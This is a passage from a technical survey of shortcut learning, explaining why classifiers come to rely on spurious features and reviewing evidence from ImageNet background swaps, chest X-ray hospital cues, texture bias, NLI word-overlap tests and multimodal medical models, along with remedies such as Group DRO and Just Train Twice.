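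### Statistical skew

Even when the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, gradient descent may take too long to reach it. The simple data in which the core input equals y show this. Let the spurious input equal y in a share p of the examples and −y in the rest, and start both weights at zero. The majority's margin is a = w_core + w_sp and the minority's is b = w_core − w_sp. For logistic loss and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues derive

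a + e^a = 2pt + 1

b + e^b = 2(1 − p)t + 1

where t is the training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Solving these for p = 0.9 gives the following weights.

| Time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 6.38 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

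At the start, every example has the same influence on the weights. Nine examples in ten push the spurious weight up and one pushes it down, so it grows almost as fast as the core weight. As training continues, an example's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). The spurious weight settles when each minority example has nine times the influence of a majority example, because there are nine times as many of the latter. That happens when the margins differ by ln 9. Since the difference is 2w_sp, the spurious weight tends to

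½ ln(p/(1 − p))

which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, but only like ln t. For the spurious weight to fall to a hundredth of the core weight, training would have to last about 10⁴⁸ units of time.

This classifier gets every training example right from the first step, but it can fail if the core feature is weaker after deployment, as it might be for half-hidden birds. If the core input shrinks to a fraction c of its training size, the classifier mislabels minority examples when c · w_core < w_sp. The last column of the table gives this threshold for c. After 100 units of time, the classifier mislabels a minority example if its core input is less than 28% of its training size.

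If the core feature is already small in training, the classifier gets minority examples wrong during training too. If the core input is s · y and the spurious input is still ±1, the first steps lower the minority's margin when s² < 2p − 1, which for p = 0.9 means s below 0.89. If s is much smaller than that, the spurious weight rises to almost ln 9 = 2.20 before the core feature has much effect. The classifier gets the minority examples right only once the core feature contributes ½ ln 17 = 1.42 to the margin, which takes about 10/s² units of time, or about 1,000 units for s = 0.1 and 100,000 for s = 0.01. Yet the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature zero weight for any s above zero.

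Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers that start from zero and minimise exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like logistic loss once margins are large. The task must meet their five conditions, and the core features must have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, which removes geometric skew. The ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the output to that of the core features then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

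To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then made a second dataset by repeating the images where the feature agreed until those images outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which classifiers can fit the data, so the second dataset has statistical skew but no geometric skew. Networks trained on it were less accurate when the spurious feature changed than networks trained on the first dataset. This held for a fully connected network on the digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

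### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the max-margin classifier can prefer the spurious feature even when the core feature equals the label y in every example. Their data also include many input dimensions of pure noise, so a classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority of examples and memorise the exceptions by their noise.

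This works because random noise patterns with many inputs overlap very little. Suppose 10 of 2,000 examples are exceptions, and each example has 1,000 noise inputs with standard deviation 1. The classifier can set its noise weights to γ times the sum of the exceptions' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label. This raises each exception's margin by about 1,000γ and changes the other examples' margins by only about 100γ in either direction. If the spurious input is ten times as large as the core input, the classifier can give all examples a margin of 1 with a weight norm of about 0.5, while a classifier that uses only the core feature needs a norm of 1.

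Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier's output depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature under three conditions. The exceptions must make up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large training set, the number of noise inputs must be large relative to the number of exceptions, and the spurious input must have a large enough scale. New exceptions have new noise, so the classifier does no better than chance on them.

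In one experiment, a linear model with 300 inputs learned from 1,000 examples. The spurious input was ten times as large as the core input and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On new data where the spurious input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was less than 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹ by then, so poor optimisation does not explain the result.

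Both features are linear here, so a preference for linear features over nonlinear ones cannot explain the result either. Availability still matters, because the theorem requires a large spurious input. The experiment also supports a stronger claim than the theorem on geometric skew. Puli and colleagues point out that a positive spurious weight does not cause mistakes if the core weight is large enough to outweigh it.

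### Larger models and minority groups

If a classifier can keep using the spurious feature by memorising the exceptions, a model with more capacity to memorise might do worse on new exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this with models of different sizes, including overparameterised ones, which are large enough to fit every training example, usually with parameters to spare. They used Waterbirds and the task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where the spurious feature is gender. They gave minority examples more weight in the loss so that each group counted equally.

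| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew. The larger models made no mistakes on the minority groups in training but many in testing, so they had apparently memorised the training examples from those groups.

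Their simulation shows why a model might memorise the minority, the 10% of its 3,000 training examples in which the spurious feature did not match the label. The spurious inputs were almost noiseless, while the core inputs were noisy enough that the best rule based on them is wrong for about 16% of examples. A model that uses the spurious inputs therefore has to memorise about 300 examples, while one that uses the core inputs has to memorise about 480. Memorising an example increases the norm of the model's weights, so the smallest-norm solution uses the spurious inputs. Small models cannot memorise enough examples, so giving the minority more weight in the training loss makes them rely on the core inputs.

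Sagawa and colleagues varied the data to check this explanation. When they replaced the spurious inputs with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer had higher worst-group error. They also discarded majority photographs until every group was the size of the smallest, which leaves fewer mistakes for a model that uses core features to memorise. On the hair task, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

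The extra weight in the loss stops helping large models for the same reason that repeated examples do not affect geometric skew. Once a linear model can fit every training example, training tends towards the same max-margin classifier with or without the extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this classifier's worst-group error can be at least two thirds when the model has enough noise inputs, whereas the error of a model without noise inputs can stay below one quarter. Their proof assumes that exceptions make up at most one example in 2,001 and that the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one.

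One limit on what these results imply about model size is that the effect appeared when minority examples had extra weight. With ordinary ERM, worst-group error was high for models of every size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* therefore studies ERM separately. It proves that, in regression, some reliance on the spurious feature can lower error on data from the same source, as the bird example illustrated.

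Second, the core feature in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation and proof does not determine the label. Puli and colleagues object that the most accurate classifier for such data uses both features, so the analysis cannot explain why a classifier relies on the spurious feature when the core feature suffices. Their linear model relied on the spurious feature even though it had fewer parameters than training examples, so overparameterisation is not necessary for this reliance.

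Third, training settings matter as well as model size. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on the hair task varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation reduced large models' worst-group error when minority examples counted more in training.

### Gradient starvation

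Another explanation is that learning one feature slows the learning of others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. If the spurious feature has produced a margin that large, the example contributes little to learning the core feature.

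In the equations above, the core weight reaches 6.90 after 1,000 units of time without a spurious feature, 6.38 with one that is right 90% of the time, and only 3.80 with one that is always right. Starvation is much weaker in the 90% case because the examples where the spurious feature is wrong keep pushing the core weight up.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network wide enough for its neural tangent kernel to stay nearly constant during training.

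They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

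To reduce starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues add a penalty called spectral decoupling, which is proportional to the squared output, f(x)², and stops margins from growing without limit. In the simple logistic example, adding 0.1 · f(x)² to each example's loss makes that loss smallest at a margin of 1.18. Only a core weight of 1.18 and a spurious weight of 0 give every example this margin.

Puli and colleagues instead argue that the penalty works because it encourages equal margins. They prove that when a linear model has fewer inputs than examples, it can give every example in their noisy data the same margin only by using the core feature alone. They also found that the penalty works on these data, which violate an assumption of the starvation theorem. Equal margins therefore explain more of the cases where the penalty helps than that theorem does.

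On real data, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 60.1% to 69.9% on recognising toxic comments. On the hair task, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.4%, but this gain is uncertain because the two runs with standard training differed so much.

### Where the predictions differ

All the accounts predict that the penalty will succeed, so its success does not show which one is right. Other changes distinguish statistical skew from the accounts based on the max-margin classifier, including geometric skew and the memorisation of exceptions.

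| Change | Max-margin accounts | Statistical skew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat majority examples | No change in reliance | More reliance | More reliance in two neural networks |
| Compute the max-margin classifier directly | Reliance can remain | No reliance | Reliance remained on handwritten digits |
| Use only the inputs y and ±y | No reliance | Reliance declines very slowly | Reliance remained after long training |

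Nagarajan and colleagues obtained all three results. The first and third show that statistical skew can make a classifier rely on the spurious feature even when the max-margin classifier would not, and the second shows that the max-margin classifier can itself rely on that feature, so slow training isn't required. The first comparison is less conclusive for neural networks, because the max-margin predictions come from linear models and training stopped after a finite time.

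Gradient starvation is harder to distinguish from statistical skew because both depend on examples losing influence as their margins grow. Starvation should weaken the classifier's response to the core feature, while statistical skew leaves some weight on the spurious feature. The drop in accuracy when the spurious feature changes is not enough alone to tell them apart, because either would make the core feature less able to outweigh the spurious one.

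The experiments on photographs do not show which mechanism is responsible either. Discarding majority photographs reduces the number of mistakes that a core-based model must memorise, but it also removes the statistical skew by making the groups equal in size. Repeating the remaining majority photographs until the groups returned to their original proportions would restore the skew without adding new examples to fit. If worst-group error stayed low, the large number of distinct majority photographs would be the more likely cause of the original failure.

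## How often do trained image and text models rely on spurious features?

In most of their data, Shah, Nagarajan, Puli and their colleagues chose the spurious features themselves. Their experiments show how a network can come to rely on such a feature, but not how often networks trained on ordinary data do so. The best evidence on that comes from studies that changed one cue and kept the rest the same. Studies that only compared accuracy in two places are harder to interpret, because places differ in many ways.

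### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) randomised the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images in each, then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one set of images, the new background came from the same class, so a fish was pasted onto the background of another fish photograph. In a second set, the background came from a class chosen at random.

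Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. The table gives results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet's categories and the other on only the nine broad classes.

| Training | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
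| All ImageNet categories | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Random backgrounds lowered the first network's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points and the second's by 14.3. Across all the networks compared, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Without the control set, the first network would have appeared to lose almost 20 points.

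The two networks did about equally well on random backgrounds, but the one trained on nine classes gained more from a matching background. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why. In follow-up experiments, training on finer categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training images made no noticeable difference. Adversarial training did not help either, which fits what Moayeri and colleagues later found.

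Image backgrounds alone contain a lot of information about an object's class. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of this apparent background information came from the size of the removed object, which was still visible in the pictures. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds classified about 23% of pictures with no object correctly.

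The researchers also searched for a background that would make the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's, and they found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. This test is much more severe than using a random background, because only one of the many backgrounds tried has to mislead the network. Even the most misleading insect backgrounds produced the answer "insect" for at most 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

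### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, changed the training data instead of the test images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Because the rates differed so much, ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone was enough to reach an AUC of 0.861.

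A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The two lower figures are better estimates of how well the network recognised pneumonia, because knowing which hospital an image came from does not help to rank patients within that hospital.

To test whether the difference in rates caused this, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

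| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did about equally well on images from its training hospitals and from Indiana when the rates were equal, and significantly worse on the Indiana images in the other four cases. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted the label while keeping the hospitals and the overall rate the same. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

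A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. When NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues mapped the influence of these tokens in the network that identified the hospital, not in the one that detected pneumonia. Their evidence therefore does not establish the claim in Ye and colleagues' 2024 survey that pneumonia networks relied on the tokens instead of on signs of the disease.

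DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems that researchers had reported as accurate detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They traced the systems' answers back to properties of the images and found that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems also failed in new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had gathered the training data, which created nearly ideal conditions for learning shortcuts.

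DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital cannot rule out such reliance. In an example from Zech and colleagues, a network meant to detect collapsed lungs might instead learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. It could then do well at every hospital whose images include treated patients. In an emergency department it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they do not have a tube yet.

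### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built a conflict test from 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, after being told that there was no right answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The table counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture, which leaves out a substantial share of the pictures because they were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

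| Who or what classified the pictures | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers had used only textures and object photographs that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately. The networks could therefore recognise each texture, but they may not have been able to recognise each shape, because the photographs contained both shape and texture. The networks did much worse than people on plain black silhouettes, but this might be because silhouettes are unlike anything in ImageNet.

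A preference for texture can raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of a whole object. Its top five predictions included the right ImageNet category 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Texture becomes a spurious cue only where people want the model to work on objects with unusual surfaces.

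The preference for texture also depends on the training images. When the researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, 81% of its answers on the conflict pictures matched the shape. The same design can therefore learn to use shape when texture stops predicting the label.

### Word overlap in sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran a conflict test on models trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models were using three shortcuts, each of which treats a second sentence as implied if it reuses words from the first in a certain way. The sentences in the table are made up to show where each shortcut fails.

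| The shortcut accepts a second sentence that | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The lawyer thanked the judge. | The judge thanked the lawyer. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first | The guard near the dancers slept. | The dancers slept. |
| is a complete clause or phrase of the first | If the train stopped, the guard waved. | The train stopped. |

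McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, with many sentence pairs on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Models trained on MNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, did very poorly on it, including BERT, then among the best language models.

We would expect this from a model that follows the shortcuts. But a model might also fail because it had rarely seen sentences of this kind. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a shortcut works well in training when few training sentences contradict it.

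BERT is far smaller than current large language models and learned from much less text, so its failure is weak evidence about them. It is even weaker evidence about reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to train language models. Reward models perform a different task and might rely on different cues, such as the length of an answer.

### Animals in front of new cameras

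Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how well an image classifier works in new locations. They used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one spot and take a photograph when an animal passes. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The table gives the share of pictures it misclassified.

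| Pictures | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The background probably explains part of the difference. Each location had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised a place could use it to guess the animal. Cropping removes most of the background, and reduced the difference in error from 22.0 points to 11.4. But cropping also means the network doesn't have to find the animal, which lowers error everywhere. The relative difference did not shrink. Error at new locations was 2.2 times as high as at familiar ones for whole pictures, and 2.4 times as high for cropped pictures.

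So something besides the wider scene must also matter. The cameras differed in make, angle and lighting, and some used infrared while others used a white flash. Beery and colleagues did not move animals from one background to another, so their results show a large loss of accuracy in new places but not how much of that loss comes from a spurious feature.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

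Newer models learn from far more varied data. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with captions using hundreds of millions of pairs. Such a model should have seen more objects in unusual places, which would make the background a less reliable cue.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested how backgrounds affect 35 image models, including CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used a neural network to fill the holes, and pasted in other objects. They ranked the combinations by how different the new object's class was from the original object's class. An image classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class. They measured the difference between two classes as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, standardised and averaged over ten classifiers.

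Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairs to the least similar, and the trend was downward for all 35 models, including CLIP. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it.

The models also used backgrounds when no object was present. On the 1,137 empty scenes, six representative models correctly named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, although they had a thousand ImageNet categories to choose from. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

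Nature scenes mostly lowered accuracy for objects that did not belong in them, but in some scenes, more often human-made ones, accuracy rose as the object became more out of place. The curves also had quite different shapes when Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by CLIP's representations of their names, or by a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings, instead of by visual similarity. The steady decline is therefore a finding about visual similarity as classifiers represent it, not about how odd a combination would seem to a person.

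In one Transformer, the researchers also looked at which class each image patch indicated. In some errors, many patches indicated the right class but the final prediction was wrong. The right class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. Such errors became only slightly more common as the background became less similar. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images in which few patches indicated the right class.

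Rubio and colleagues found a strong shortcut in XLS-R-300M, a pretrained speech model they had adapted to detect fake speech. They added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the recordings. In one version of the detector, this multiplied a standard measure of its errors by 44 to 67, but the measure started near zero (0.004), so the ratio makes the effect look larger than it was. In another version, which started at 0.109, the same changes multiplied the measure by at most 2.4.

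The detector takes in only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the beginning might have pushed out most of the speech. But silence at the end, which should not do this, also had a large effect. More data did not necessarily weaken the cue. When Rubio and colleagues added a second collection of recordings to the training data, the real and fake examples differed even more in their silences, because the new collection had the same bias.

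### Medical shortcuts in multimodal models

Large multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer in words, can also rely on shortcuts. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, studied small open models from the OpenFlamingo family. They asked the models whether a photograph of a skin lesion was benign or malignant, and searched for cues without deciding in advance what to look for:

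1. A CLIP-type model scored how well each photograph matched each of about 20,000 words.
2. For every word, the researchers found the direction in the multimodal model's internal activations that best predicted those scores.
3. They calculated how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant", and ranked the words by the size of the change.

To check the method, the researchers trained models on artificial pictures that contained a spurious feature with a known effect. The method's ranking gave the right direction for that effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between the words and the model's answers. The ranking did not work for cues that depend on where something is in the picture.

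For skin lesions, two of the highest-ranked words were "tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of purple rash. The photographs that matched these words best showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When the researchers drew such marks on generated pictures of skin, the model gave "malignant" a higher probability. This confirms that the model relies on the ink, though the test used artificial images.

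The effect also depended on the prompt. The marks raised the probability of "malignant" on both lighter and darker skin when the prompt had no worked examples, but only on darker skin when it had some. A multimodal model's reliance on a cue therefore depends on the prompt as well as on training, so a test with one prompt may not predict its behaviour with another.

Janizek and colleagues also found that a model assigned a lower probability of malignancy to generated pictures of faces and scalps than to those of plain skin. This is less clearly a shortcut, because a lesion's location on the body may be legitimate medical evidence. For chest X-rays, the ranking suggested that the model used pacemaker wires and other equipment as signs of illness, but the researchers did not test this by editing the images. Their method needs access to a model's internal activations, so they could not apply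 it to commercial systems.

These results show that models still rely on spurious features after broad pretraining, but they cannot show how much broad pretraining has reduced this reliance. Measuring that would require comparing models that differ only in the breadth of their training data.

### When accuracy rises in both settings

The main evidence against frequent reliance on spurious features comes from comparisons across many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that, under many natural shifts, a model's accuracy in the new setting rises in line with its accuracy in the old one. If models often gained accuracy by learning cues that fail elsewhere, we would expect higher accuracy in the old setting to sometimes come with lower accuracy in the new one.

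Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern. Their five ImageNet-trained networks scored between 91.0% and 96.8% on the original photographs and between 56.1% and 77.6% on random backgrounds, and the networks ranked in the same order on both. The better networks also improved at classifying backgrounds alone, but more slowly, and they tended to lose less accuracy when the background was random. So progress on ImageNet did not come mainly from greater reliance on backgrounds.

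But all five networks did worse on random backgrounds than on matching ones. The bird example shows how accuracy can rise in both settings while a model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose a classifier uses the background on a random fifth of the images and the bird's shape on the rest. The background is right 95% of the time in the old setting and 50% in the new one. If better training raises the accuracy of the shape cue from 80% to 95%, the classifier's accuracy rises from 83% to 95% in the old setting and from 74% to 86% in the new one. Plotting new accuracy against old gives a straight line, but accuracy stays nine percentage points lower in the new setting however accurate the shape cue becomes.

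The relation does not hold if the classifiers differ mainly in how much they use the background. In the original bird example, the background classifier was more accurate than the shape classifier in the old setting but much less accurate in the new one.

Zech and colleagues' five training sets produced this reversed pattern. The better a network did on new images from the two original hospitals, the worse it always did in Indiana. The networks had the same design and amount of training data, and differed only in how well the hospital predicted the label in that data. Accuracy in the old setting is therefore a good guide to accuracy in a new one when models differ mainly in general ability, but a poor guide when they differ in how much they gain from a spurious cue.

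### Benchmarks built around a strong cue

Many of the most severe failures come from benchmarks that researchers designed to produce them. In Waterbirds, for example, birds appear on matching backgrounds in 95% of the training images, a figure that isn't based on how often the two match in nature.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice. They trained networks to mark which pixels belong to a waterbird and which to a landbird. The background matched the bird in 95% of the images in one version of the training data, and in 50% in the other, where it therefore gave no information about the type of bird. Both versions had the same number of images, and the test images contained all four combinations of bird and background equally often. The table shows how the networks labelled the pixels that belonged to a bird.

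| Network | Background matches in training | Right kind of bird | Wrong kind of bird | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50% | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Transformer | 50% | 91.5% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Transformer | 95% | 87.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% |

The strong correlation roughly doubled the number of pixels that the ResNet-50 assigned to the wrong kind of bird. The network still relied only partly on the background. If it had found every bird but chosen its kind from the background alone, it would have been wrong on about half of the bird pixels. Achara and colleagues found a similar increase with photographs of cats and dogs, which they selected so that one animal was usually indoors and the other outdoors.

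How common such failures are outside benchmarks depends on how often real datasets contain a cue this strong. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in four collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays. It uses networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell positive from negative images, that property could serve as a shortcut. This happened with COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not with the three collections that medical professionals curated.

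Four collections are too few to give a rate, and the three clean ones might contain other cues. But the result suggests that careful data collection helps, and that studies of a popular early dataset may overstate the problem elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcut learning a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few imaging models fit for clinical use. This judgement about the cause does not establish how many models were affected.

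Researchers can also miss a cue they don't suspect. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used scanners from different makers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted.

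### What can be said about prevalence

The answer depends on what we count. If we count models, nearly all image classifiers trained on ImageNet seem to rely on backgrounds to some extent. Every network for which Xiao and colleagues report the effect of a random background lost accuracy, and so did all 35 of Bersch and colleagues' models as backgrounds became less similar. Neither group chose its models at random, but the models vary so much in design that the selection is unlikely to explain the result.

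The share of images affected is smaller. Xiao and colleagues estimate that networks trained on their nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. The 35% figure is probably too high, because some of those failures must come from the cutting and pasting, which lowered accuracy even when the new background came from the same class.

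Zech and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when models were tested at a different hospital in three of the five comparisons using the natural data. The other two were tests in Indiana, where AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725 and from 0.802 to 0.756. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these tests could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The three significant losses may not all come from shortcuts, since the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled the images.

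None of these figures estimates how many models in use would fail badly because of a spurious feature. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample datasets and models at random, list the candidate cues before testing, change each cue separately, and report the cues that turned out not to matter. Until someone does this, we can reasonably expect an ordinary image classifier to use the background to some extent and to lose perhaps 5 to 20 percentage points of accuracy if backgrounds stopped matching the objects.

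## What reduces the reliance, and what limits every remedy?

No training method can distinguish a core feature from a spurious one if the two agree on every example. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs in which every waterbird is on water, every landbird is on land, and the bird's shape is always clear. The shape and the background then predict the labels equally well.

| Shape | Background | Training images | Answer from shape | Answer from background |
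|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 500 | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird | Land | 500 | Landbird | Landbird |
| Waterbird | Land | 0 | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird | Water | 0 | Landbird | Waterbird |

Both rules correctly classify every training image and every held-out image from the same source. They differ only in the last two rows, for which there are no images. Someone who wanted to sort scenes instead of birds could have collected the same photographs and split them into the same two classes, so no one can tell from these photographs, or from more of the same kind, which rule is intended.

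D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models can behave very differently once deployed.

The missing information has to come from another source. A developer can find photographs for the empty rows and label each example's group, so that training can give the rare groups more weight. Collecting data in several environments helps if the correlation between bird and background varies among them. The developer can also intervene, for instance by pasting a bird onto a new background and keeping its label. Finally, the developer can use a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which features are likely to be core. Every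 remedy relies on at least one of these sources and can fail when that information is missing or wrong.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses a group label for every training example. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In the original bird example, the background was right in 95% of the training images and the shape cue in 90%. A classifier that follows the background gets everything wrong in its worst group, while one that follows shape is wrong on about 10% of every group. Group DRO therefore prefers shape, and gives up five points of average accuracy on the training data to get it.

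The usual algorithm trains on all the groups at every step and raises the weight of groups whose loss has been high. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses, because models tend to generalise worse on small groups. Waterbirds has 3,498 training images in its largest group and 56 in its smallest, so this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group.

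Group DRO, like giving extra weight to minority examples, stops helping if a large network memorises the small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that developers counter this with strong weight decay and early stopping.

Group DRO also protects only the groups that someone has listed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that there is always at least one group whose omission from the list means that either ERM's solution is already optimal for the shortened list or some optimal solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. An incomplete list can still help, though. When the researchers revealed only one identity category in a dataset of toxic comments and tested on all categories, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

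### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Group labels take a lot of work to collect, so several methods estimate the groups instead. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model with ERM, collects the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. If the first model relies on the background, its mistakes should mostly be birds shown against a background that is unusual for their class.

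The bird example shows why this works and what it assumes. A first model that follows the background misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 training images. If each of these images counts 19 times, the background predicts the correct label in exactly half of the reweighted data, while shape still does so in 90%, so the second model learns shape.

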